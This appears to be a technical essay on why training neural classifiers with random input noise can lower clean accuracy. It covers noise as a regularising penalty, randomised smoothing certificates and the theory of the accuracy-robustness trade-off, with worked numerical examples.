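A similar argument applies to classification accuracy. A small change in a network's output affects accuracy only if it changes the predicted class, which happens only for inputs where the top two classes were nearly tied.

Tumer and Ghosh, in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, work out the cost for a single input. At the best boundary, two classes are equally likely. Move a small distance $x$ away and their probabilities differ by about $sx$, where $s$ is the difference between the slopes of the two probabilities. A classifier that puts its boundary a distance $b$ from the best one picks the less likely class for all inputs in between. Adding up the differences gives an extra error of

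$$\tfrac12b^2s$$

Tumer and Ghosh's formula for the extra classification error leaves out the density of inputs near the boundary, which should multiply it. They study averaging the outputs of several classifiers, not input noise. But if noise moves the boundary in proportion to $\sigma^2$, as Bishop's result suggests, the extra error is proportional to $\sigma^4$.

For example, take two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0 and gives 15.87% errors. Moving it to 0.1 changes the prediction for 2.4% of inputs. About 1.27% become wrong, but 1.15% become right, so the error rises by only 0.12 percentage points. Moving the boundary to 0.2 raises the error by 0.48 points, four times as much. Noise would not move the boundary in this example, because it blurs both classes equally, so any loss requires some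 asymmetry between the classes.

A more general result allows for different numbers of near-ties. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, write $\eta(x)$ for the probability of class 1 at input $x$ and assume that

$$\Pr\big(0<|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C_0t^\alpha$$

A large $\alpha$ means near-ties are rare. If the classifier's estimate of $\eta$ is off by at most $\delta$, its error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most $2C_0\delta^{1+\alpha}$. Noise shifts the estimate in proportion to $\sigma^2$, so this bound grows as $\sigma^{2(1+\alpha)}$. When $\eta$ passes through ½ at a steady slope, $\alpha$ is usually 1 and the bound grows as $\sigma^4$. With many near-ties, $\alpha$ can be close to 0 and the bound grows almost as fast as $\sigma^2$. With no near-ties, sufficiently weak noise does not lower clean accuracy.

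The last case requires a gap between the classes. Suppose instead that every point inside a circle of radius 1 belongs to one class and every point outside it to the other, with inputs spread evenly across the boundary. Training with weak noise shrinks the best boundary to a circle of radius about $1-\sigma^2/2$. The points in the ring between the two circles are not near-ties, so misclassifying each one counts as a full error. With $\sigma=0.1$, the classifier gets about 1% of the points inside the original circle wrong, and doubling $\sigma^2$ doubles that share. Audibert and Tsybakov's bound does not apply here because the noise-trained output is far from the true probability just inside the circle, however weak the noise.

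People agree on the labels of most photographs, so image classes seem more like this circle than like overlapping bell curves. If there are also few photographs near the boundary, the loss would still be small, but a small loss alone does not show that the $\sigma^4$ rule holds.

### With limited data, noise can help or hurt

So far we have assumed that the ordinary model is the best possible one. A model trained on a limited sample also has error from variance, which a penalty can reduce.

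Consider a linear model with 50 uncorrelated features of variance 1, whose true weights have a total squared length of 1. The 1,000 training targets contain random errors of variance 1. After ordinary training, the sampling variance $v$, which is the mean squared error due to the particular sample, is $50\times1/1000=0.05$. Input noise multiplies all the fitted weights by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. That adds bias but shrinks the sampling errors, and the excess error on clean inputs becomes

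$$\frac{\sigma^4+v}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

This is 0.050 with no noise. It falls to a minimum of 0.0476 at $\sigma^2=0.05$, returns to 0.050 near $\sigma^2=0.105$ and reaches 0.072 at $\sigma^2=0.25$. The best noise variance equals $v$, and for $v$ below 1, noise helps if its variance is less than $2v/(1-v)$.

Whether noise lowers or raises the excess error can therefore depend on the amount of data. With 20,000 examples, $v$ is 0.0025, and the amount of noise that was best for 1,000 examples raises the excess error from 0.0025 to 0.0045.

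For features with unequal variances, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give a condition for the best penalty. Its strength, $n\sigma^2$, must equal the variance of the target errors divided by a weighted average of the squared true weights along the principal components. Stronger noise is therefore appropriate when the targets are less reliable or truly depend less on the inputs. Hastie likewise finds that ridge regression helps most when there are many features per example or the signal is weak.

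Training with noise can improve classification too. Dhifallah and Lu simulated a two-class problem with 10% of the labels flipped. Training on $\ell$ noisy copies of each example lowered the test error for networks with fewer than $\ell$ hidden units per example. Koistinen and Holmstrom's small networks also made fewer errors after training with noise, which is consistent with the same explanation.

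A little noise always helps in the formula above, but not in general. Timmermans and Alvarez's condition also always gives a positive penalty, but it measures the error at the same inputs used in training. For new inputs, and models with more weights than examples, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) notes that the best ridge penalty can be zero or negative. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports the same for certain two-layer neural networks. This is probably because the surplus weights already regularise these models. Noise variance cannot be negative, so where the best penalty is negative, even weak noise increases the clean error.

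The loss also grows differently when a model is away from the population optimum, the weights that would be best for it with unlimited data. The true error is flat to first order at the optimum but not at the model's weights, so moving them by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$ raises or lowers the error by an amount also proportional to $\sigma^2$. Gotoh and colleagues find the corresponding term in their own problem. It is of order $\delta/n$ for $n$ data points, can be positive or negative, and disappears as $n$ grows. When they predicted breast cancer diagnoses from 569 cases, a little protection improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1%. In the investment example, no amount of protection improved the average. The same reasoning applies to a network that stops training early.

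### Error can change without accuracy changing

In the example with 50 features, noise multiplies every weight by the same factor. If the model were a classifier that predicted one class for positive outputs and the other for negative ones, its predictions, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same while its squared error fell and then rose. Noise can affect accuracy only if it changes the weights relative to one another.

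The penalty from injected noise lowers clean accuracy when features have unequal variances. Take two equally common classes and two features that are independent within each class, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The class averages are 1 and −1 on the first feature and 0.1 and −0.1 on the second, so both features are equally informative. With unlimited data, the best classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance and misclassifies 7.9% of inputs. Training noise adds $\sigma^2$ to each variance, which reduces the second feature's weight much more than the first's. The error on clean inputs rises by about 0.02 percentage points at $\sigma^2=0.001$, to 9.0% at $\sigma^2=0.01$, and to 13.7% at $\sigma^2=0.1$.

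Now suppose that 50 features replace the second feature, each also with variance 0.01 but with no information about the class. The classifier knows the variances and estimates the class averages from 100 examples. Dividing small errors in those estimates by a small variance puts large weights on useless features, and the classifier typically misclassifies about 20.7% of examples. Noise of variance 0.1 shrinks those weights and lowers the error to about 15.9%, almost exactly the best possible.

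The same noise lowers clean accuracy by almost six points in one problem and raises it by almost five in the other. The effect depends on whether the features the noise suppresses carry information about the class or mostly sampling error.

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, reach a similar conclusion for linear models. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, and noise injection is one form of it. They find that augmentation improves classification when the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds, and that bias that harms predictions of a number often has no effect on predictions of a class. The two-feature classifier above loses accuracy through the ridge-like part of augmentation, so their claim that this part always improves performance on new data is too strong.

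### Noise as large as the distance between classes

Strong noise can cause losses that no expansion around the minimum would predict. Suppose there are three equally common inputs, at −1, 0 and 1, and only the middle one belongs to the class "yes". With Gaussian noise of standard deviation below about 0.85, the best classifier for noisy inputs still classifies all three clean inputs correctly. Above 0.85, a noisy value of 0 is more likely to come from one of the two neighbours than from the middle input. The best classifier then outputs "no" everywhere, and clean accuracy drops at once from 100% to 67%.

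Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) give a similar reason in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*. Strong noise can harm clean accuracy because the network is then trained to give the same label to a clean picture and a corrupted version that barely resembles it. In the three-point example, neither different weights nor a larger network would help, because the wrong answer at 0 scores better on the training objective.

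Real classes contain many such groups of examples at different distances from their neighbours. These groups would start to lose accuracy at different noise levels, so the total loss of accuracy could rise smoothly. A smooth curve of accuracy against noise is therefore weak evidence for the $\sigma^4$ rule unless it includes noise much smaller than those distances.

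## Costs of noise that the penalty does not explain

The sensitivity penalty describes the average effect of noise on training over many draws. Each draw also pushes the weights in a random direction, and noise added at prediction time hides part of the input. Either effect could lower clean accuracy even where the penalty does no harm.

### Random training steps

In their 2021 paper on heavy tails, Camuto and colleagues split the change that noise makes to the training loss into two parts. One is the average over all possible draws, which contains the sensitivity penalty. The other is whatever the particular draw adds to or subtracts from that average. This random part averages to zero, so it gives training no consistent direction, but it disturbs every step. (It is separate from the remainder in the formula for $R$, which consists of higher-order terms of the average.)

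A model with a single weight shows both the average and the random part of the gradient. Suppose the output is $wx$, the values of $w$, $x$ and the correct output are all 1, and noise $\xi$ is added to the input. The gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12(w(x+\xi)-1)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $\xi+\xi^2$. The square appears because the noise enters twice, through the error and through the input that multiplies it. The average gradient is $\sigma^2$, which equals the gradient of the penalty $\tfrac12\sigma^2w^2$. The random part, $\xi+\xi^2-\sigma^2$, is lopsided. A draw of 0.6 gives a gradient of 0.96, but a draw of −0.6 gives only −0.24.

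The same thing happens in deeper networks, where the gradient for each weight is a noisy activation times a noisy error signal. Camuto and colleagues prove that with additive Gaussian noise, the activations have tails no heavier than Gaussian, but the gradients may have tails as heavy as exponential, so very large steps can be much more common than under a Gaussian. For noise that multiplies the activations, their bound allows heavier tails as the network gets deeper.

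To study the consequences, they model the steps with α-stable noise, a family of distributions that is Gaussian at α = 2 and has heavier tails as α falls. Occasional large jumps can carry the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss, which may be useful, but lopsided jumps can also keep the weights away from the bottom of a valley. In a simulation with the loss $w^4/4-w^2/2$, which is lowest at w = −1 and w = 1, the weight spent most of its time slightly away from those points when α was 1.9. When α was 1.1 and the noise was lopsided, it settled much further away.

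The link between the proof and the model is weak. For α below 2, α-stable noise has infinite variance, whereas noise with exponential tails has finite variance and becomes more Gaussian when averaged over a large batch. Camuto and colleagues found that gradient noise still looks far from Gaussian when averaged over a whole training set. But they pooled the noise across all the weights in a layer, and pooling Gaussian noise of different sizes also produces heavy tails.

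Their experiments are more direct. In one, fully connected networks learned a sum of sine waves, and each training step averaged the loss over several noise draws. Averaging keeps the mean effect of the noise and shrinks only the random part. Networks trained with 16 draws per step reached a lower training loss than those trained with one. When they added artificial skewed, heavy-tailed noise to the 16-draw gradients, training followed the same path as with one draw. Adding Gaussian noise instead did less damage.

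They also compared noise with the penalty on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They trained two-layer convolutional networks and four-layer fully connected networks without regularisation, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, or with $R$ added to the loss instead of noise. The convolutional networks trained with the penalty had consistently lower test loss than those trained with noise. In discussing this comparison, the researchers claim the advantage only for convolutional networks.

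If the penalty does better than the noise it approximates, some other effect of the noise must be harmful, but that effect need not be randomness. $R$ omits the higher-order terms of the average, which may matter at a variance of 0.1. Averaging over several draws avoids this problem. Camuto and colleagues report such a test for noise that multiplies activations. On held-out data, extra draws began to help only as the noise grew stronger. In the group's 2020 experiments on SVHN, also at a variance of 0.1, noise and the penalty gave similar test-loss curves. This is compatible with the penalty doing better if the gap is consistent but small.

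These comparisons also measure loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same, and they use networks much smaller than ResNet-18. Random steps could do more or less harm in larger networks. The bound for multiplicative noise gets worse with depth, but engineers usually reduce the step size late in training, which dampens random movement. I therefore would not generalise from these results. Random steps can hurt small networks, but how much they contribute to a two-point loss of accuracy in ResNet-18 is unknown.

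### One noisy look at the input

Noise at prediction can lower accuracy in a way that no training method can avoid. The best classifier for noisy inputs cannot be more accurate than the best classifier for clean ones, because anyone with the clean input could add the noise themselves. Suppose one class always produces the input −1 and the other always produces 1. A classifier can be right every time on clean inputs, but with one noisy reading, the best possible accuracy is 97.7% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 84.1% at $\sigma=1$.

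In pictures, noise again obscures fine detail most. Two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by 0.1 in all 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 5.5 apart in Euclidean distance. An ideal classifier given both clean pictures would almost never confuse them under noise with $\sigma=0.5$. If they differed by 0.1 in only 30 values, it would be wrong 29% of the time.

The randomness also gives some protection against adversaries. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, analyse networks that make one noisy prediction per input. They show that noise gives similar inputs similar probabilities for each possible answer, and from this they derive an upper limit on how much accuracy an attack can remove. The noise can also go into a hidden layer, in which case the protection depends on how far an adversary can move that layer's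 activations.

For Gaussian noise on the input, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give the explicit bound

$$\text{clean accuracy}-\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is measured in Euclidean distance and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The right-hand side is the most that a shift of length $\varepsilon$ can change the probability of any event under the noise. It is 38 percentage points when $\varepsilon=\sigma$ and 4 points when $\varepsilon=\sigma/10$.

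This bounds the accuracy a noisy classifier loses to an attack, but not the clean accuracy it loses to the noise itself. With enough noise, a classifier guesses at random, so the gap between its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack is zero. Pinot and colleagues take the bound as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in such classifiers, but that would also require clean accuracy to stay high despite the noise. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached over 82% clean accuracy, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of length 0.5. In the 2019 experiments, the balance between clean accuracy and robustness likewise depended on the amount of noise.

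### Voting over many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing removes most of the randomness by voting over many noisy copies of the input. In the example with inputs at −1 and 1 and $\sigma=1$, the underlying classifier, called the base classifier, labels each noisy copy correctly 84% of the time, so a majority vote over many copies is almost always right. Voting fails only where the base classifier gets most of the noisy copies wrong.

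*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the version of the method that later work builds on. Its program gives no answer if the leading class has too small a lead in the vote to pass a statistical test. With 100 noisy copies of each picture and $\sigma=0.25$, it gave no answer for 12% of pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The share fell to 1% with 10,000 copies.

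To guarantee an answer, the program first uses a small batch of copies to guess the winning class. It then draws a much larger fresh batch and calculates a lower limit $p_A$ on the probability of that class, along with an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability of any other. No perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the winner. In practice Cohen and colleagues set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At $\sigma=0.5$, a class with 90% of the votes has a radius of 0.64 and one with 99% has a radius of 1.16.

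The proof uses the worst base classifier that would still produce the observed votes. For a perturbation $\delta$, that classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Moving the input by $\delta$ lowers the winning class's share to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof does not depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

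The formula requires $p_A$ to be a share of all the noisy copies, but some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, point out that if 90% of copies are discarded and one class wins 90% of the rest, that class has only 9% of all copies. In one of their examples, using the share of surviving copies in the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. Using shares of all the copies restores a valid guarantee and leaves the predictions unchanged.

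A large radius requires a large $\sigma$, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers with the same strength of noise as they used at prediction, using a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size.

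| σ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.5 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 57% | 46% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 44% | 38% |

The ImageNet figures come from 500 pictures, so each could easily be off by two points. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also reports measurements of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Cohen and colleagues had released. Its accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes, with a median of 91%. If its overall accuracy was about 90%, smoothing lowered it by roughly 7 points at $\sigma=0.12$ and 43 points at $\sigma=1$.

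These losses combine the effects of training on noise and voting over it. Accuracy is far lower when the network votes without having trained on noise. When Mohapatra and colleagues applied the vote to the ordinary network, median per-class accuracy fell to 15% at $\sigma=0.12$. At $\sigma=0.5$, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy and one had 98%, so the network was giving nearly every noisy picture the same label. Most of that failure comes from the network's unfamiliarity with noisy inputs, since training on noise repairs it. Training on noise therefore raises a smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, despite any loss from the penalty.

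### Why voting shrinks some classes

Smoothing a two-class linear classifier doesn't change any of its predictions. Its boundary is flat, so more than half of an input's noisy copies always land on the same side as the input. Cohen and colleagues prove this for any $\sigma$. In a two-class problem, the majority vote itself can therefore lower accuracy only if the boundary is curved or broken into pieces.

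Mohapatra and colleagues study curved boundaries. Suppose one class occupies a ball of radius 1 and another class occupies everything outside it. Just inside the edge of the ball, more than half of an input's noisy copies land outside, so the vote assigns that input to the other class. As $\sigma$ grows, the region assigned to the ball's class shrinks until even the centre is assigned to the other class. This happens at $\sigma=0.65$ in three dimensions and at $\sigma=0.14$ in fifty, because for the same $\sigma$ the noise vector is typically longer in more dimensions.

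They prove a similar result for cone-shaped regions, which extend infinitely in one direction. The tip retreats by a distance proportional to $\sigma$, and a narrow cone loses more than a wide one, but the region never disappears.

For a 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 picture, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 28, which is the distance from a uniformly mid-grey picture to a white one. A ball-shaped region that contained only valid pictures would vanish at about this noise level. But the classifiers in the table still got 66% of pictures right at $\sigma=0.5$ and 47% at $\sigma=1$, so their class regions must extend well beyond real pictures, as we would expect after training on noisy ones. The ball therefore helps explain the mechanism but is poor at predicting the noise level at which a trained classifier fails.

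The losses fall unevenly across classes. Mohapatra and colleagues used noise in both training and voting on CIFAR-10, and found that accuracy on cats, the worst class at both noise levels, fell from 68% at $\sigma=0.12$ to 21% at $\sigma=1$, while accuracy on the best class fell from 93% to 73%. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls such gaps a serious fairness issue and a reason to prefer smaller values of $\sigma$.

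Beyond a certain point, more noise does not even increase robustness. The average guaranteed radius, with misclassified pictures counted as zero, rose from 0.28 at $\sigma=0.12$ to 0.51 at $\sigma=0.5$, then fell to 0.32 at $\sigma=3$. The pictures that the classifier still got right had larger radii, but there were too few of them to offset the misclassified ones.

Training on noise can partly offset the shrinking, because it spreads the examples of a compact class over a larger region. With strong noise, though, the expanded class can take over part of its neighbours' regions. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to improve the balance by averaging the training loss over several noisy copies of each picture, much as Camuto and colleagues had averaged over several draws. At $\sigma=0.12$, using 25 copies instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 67% to 78% and on the best from 94%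 to 96%. At $\sigma=1$, accuracy on the worst class rose from 22% to 27%, while accuracy on the best fell from 73% to 72%.

This is some evidence that random training steps also reduce accuracy outside Camuto and colleagues' small networks. But less randomness alone would not explain why, with 50 copies, the worst class did worse than with one copy at three of the four noise levels and fell to zero accuracy at $\sigma=0.5$.

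### Denoising, variable noise and cheaper guarantees

The 2019 figures are no longer the best available. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues introduced a method in which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The radius formula still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier.

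*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports clean accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 of 86.6% at $\sigma=0.25$, 73.5% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1, compared with 77%, 66% and 47% in 2019. On ImageNet it reports 74.4% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 56.0% at 1, compared with 57% and 44%.

A denoiser uses what it has learned about pictures to interpret what remains after noise is added, but it cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed. The 17-point gain on ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$ therefore means that much of the 2019 error did not come from lost information. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$, where accuracy barely changed, lost information may be the larger problem. Noise does more damage to small pictures. Cohen and colleagues explain that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a picture with twice the width and height can tolerate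 twice the $\sigma$.

The newer systems use much larger classifiers, with 87 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 305 million for ImageNet. Those classifiers would probably be more accurate than the 2019 networks on clean pictures without smoothing, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the clean-accuracy loss has fallen by the same amount.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid using strong noise on every picture. Their system first estimates which of several noise levels would give a picture the largest guaranteed radius, then classifies the picture by vote at that level. An adversary might change the estimate, so they smooth the estimator as well. The guarantee covers only the distance within which neither the noise level nor the class can change. Certifying a picture takes about 60% longer than with a fixed noise level.

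After further training of the classifier, clean accuracy was 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.0% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is much better than the 48.0% from a fixed $\sigma$ of 1, but below the 73.5% from a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5, which also had higher certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. At radii of 1.75 and above, the variable system has higher certified accuracy than a fixed $\sigma$ of 1, while a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 has no certified accuracy. Choosing the noise for each input lets one system cover a wide range of radii, with some loss of clean accuracy.

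*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by replacing the large batch of noisy copies used for the guarantee with a single noisy copy. If the base classifier's confidence on that copy exceeds a threshold, the system approves the prediction. The researchers set the threshold beforehand by running the full procedure on a few hundred unlabelled pictures. Choosing the class still takes a vote over 50 copies, so each picture needs 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000.

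The faster check also gives a weaker guarantee. It limits how often, on average, the system approves a prediction that an adversary has changed (to 5% of inputs in these experiments), but it guarantees nothing about any particular input. At a radius of zero and $\sigma=0.5$ on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave a correct and approved answer for 56.8% of pictures with the faster check and 60.0% with the full procedure. For a vision transformer with a denoiser, the figures were 59.6% and 59.4%. Both are well below the 74.4% that Sun and colleagues report for a similar system at the same nominal noise level, so details of the setup evidently matter a lot. These percentages exclude correct answers that the system did not approve. The faster check does not change the vote that chooses the class, so it saves computing time but recovers none of the clean accuracy lost to smoothing.

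## The view that the data set accuracy against robustness

Some data may not permit any classifier to be both accurate and robust. Making a network robust would then lower its clean accuracy whatever the training method, even with unlimited examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known argument for this view in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They constructed a simple distribution of inputs and proved that every highly accurate classifier for it fails when an adversary makes modest changes to the inputs.

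### One strong feature and many weak ones

The distribution has two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each input consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(my,1)$$

Suppose $p=0.95$, $m=0.1$ and $d=900$. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 900 matches it 99.87% of the time, because their random variation mostly cancels. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

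Now let an adversary change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $2m$, the adversary can subtract $2my$ from each weak feature, which moves its mean from $my$ to $-my$. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for $p\ge\tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon\ge2m$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

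$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The theorem covers every classifier, including networks of any size.

The proof compares attacked inputs with clean ones. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $\beta$ its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. The clean error is $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$, which is at most $\delta$. Take an input with label 1 and strong feature 1, and attack its weak features. It now looks like a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature disagrees with the label. The classifier gives the same answers to both kinds of input, but the correct answers are opposite, so it is right about the attacked inputs as often as it is wrong about the clean ones. Averaged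 over the two labels, that rate is $\beta$. By the same reasoning, the classifier is right about a share $\alpha$ of attacked inputs whose strong feature disagrees. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

$$p\beta+(1-p)\alpha\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\alpha+(1-p)\beta\big)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1, 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a standard type of linear classifier gives every weak feature a weight of zero, which leaves only the strong feature. A weak feature with weight $w$ adds $wm$ on average to the score of the correct class, but the adversary can subtract $w\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $m$, the feature no longer raises that score on average but still adds random variation.

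### The same weak features under random noise

Random noise raises some weak features and lowers others, so most of it cancels in the average. For a classifier that uses only the 900 weak features, the figures are:

| Change to the weak features | Size per feature | Euclidean length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99.87% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 15 | 99.6% |
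| Adversarial shift of 2m | 0.2 | 6 | 0.13% |

Although the noise vector is two and a half times as long as the adversarial shift, it typically moves the average of the features by only 0.017, while the adversary moves it by 0.2.

The same contrast appears in training. With unlimited data, the best classifier for clean inputs combines the strong and weak features and is right 99.95% of the time. Training with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$ on every feature lowers this by about 0.004 percentage points, because the classifier still uses the weak features. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.2$ makes the classifier drop them, which lowers clean accuracy to 95%. On this view, adversarial training should cause a large loss and random noise almost none, which would leave the two-point loss in the German Aerospace Center's experiment unexplained.

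Noise mostly suppresses directions with little variance, so its predicted effect depends on how much the fragile features vary. Here the weak features rise and fall together with the label, so their combined direction has a variance of 10, more than any other direction in the data. By contrast, the predictive feature in the earlier example had a variance of only 0.01, and noise of variance 0.1 lowered accuracy by almost six points.

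The prediction for adversarial training depends on the norm used to limit the adversary's change. If the norm is Euclidean, reversing the strong feature requires a change of length 2, whereas moving all the weak features to the other class's mean requires one of length 6. With a limit just above 1, an adversary can always flip the sign of the strong feature, but a classifier that averages the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time. The weak features are fragile only because the original limit lets the adversary change all 900 by the full amount at once.

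### Predictive but fragile features in pictures

A constructed distribution shows that a conflict is possible, not that photographs contain one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for one in real pictures. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if $\mathbb E[y f(x)]$ is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed change to each input:

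$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is what the paper calls non-robust, or fragile.

To test whether such features predict real labels, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class at random, and changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since a picture that is plainly a dog may be labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

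Some robust information could have leaked into the new labels, so they also ran a stricter version in which the target class depended on the original class. For example, every dog image might be relabelled as a cat. Robust features are then consistently paired with the wrong label, and a network that learned them would do worse on the test set. Test accuracy was still 43.7%.

This is good evidence that fragile features carry real information about the classes and that networks can learn from them, but it doesn't show that high accuracy requires them. A network that learned the robust features in the same pictures well enough might also reach 95% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

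They also analyse two Gaussian classes under a Euclidean limit, where adversarial training turns out to resemble noise injection. The adversarially trained model overestimates the variance of the data. For a direction with true variance $s$, it learns

$$\frac s2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac s\lambda+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. When $1/\lambda$ is much smaller than $s$, this is about $s+2/\lambda$, the same variance that the model would learn from inputs with added noise of variance $2/\lambda$. In this model both methods make the classifier rely less on directions with little variance, so the sharp contrast from the weak-feature example disappears.

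### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where an adversary can push them across. TRADES, a training method based on splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error, penalises the two separately.

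In their example, inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between the two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its robust error equals its clean error, which is 50%. No classifier has both a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 50%.

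The formula holds for every classifier on any data, so it does not imply a trade-off. A classifier can often reduce its boundary error without adding clean errors, for instance by moving its boundary into an empty gap between the classes. In the example, accuracy and robustness conflict because the stripes leave no gap. Many of the adversary's changes there also alter the true class. Liu calls these relevant perturbations, and a different training objective would not require the same answer on both sides of a true class boundary.

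Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a more general condition: robustness costs accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. For a single output $f$ and the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, he proves that

$$\text{clean loss}+\text{adversarial loss}\;\ge\;\frac16\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

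If every accurate predictor changes sharply near typical inputs, the right-hand side is large and the two losses cannot both be small.

The right-hand side is closely related to the sensitivity penalty. For a small Euclidean limit, the largest squared change in output is about $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, which contains the same squared slope as the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an adversary's 55-fold advantage over random noise of the same length becomes 3,072-fold when squared. The regularisation explanation therefore also predicts a much larger loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training than under noise of the same length, so the size of the gap alone cannot distinguish that explanation from a conflict in the data.

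### An exact trade-off for two bell curves

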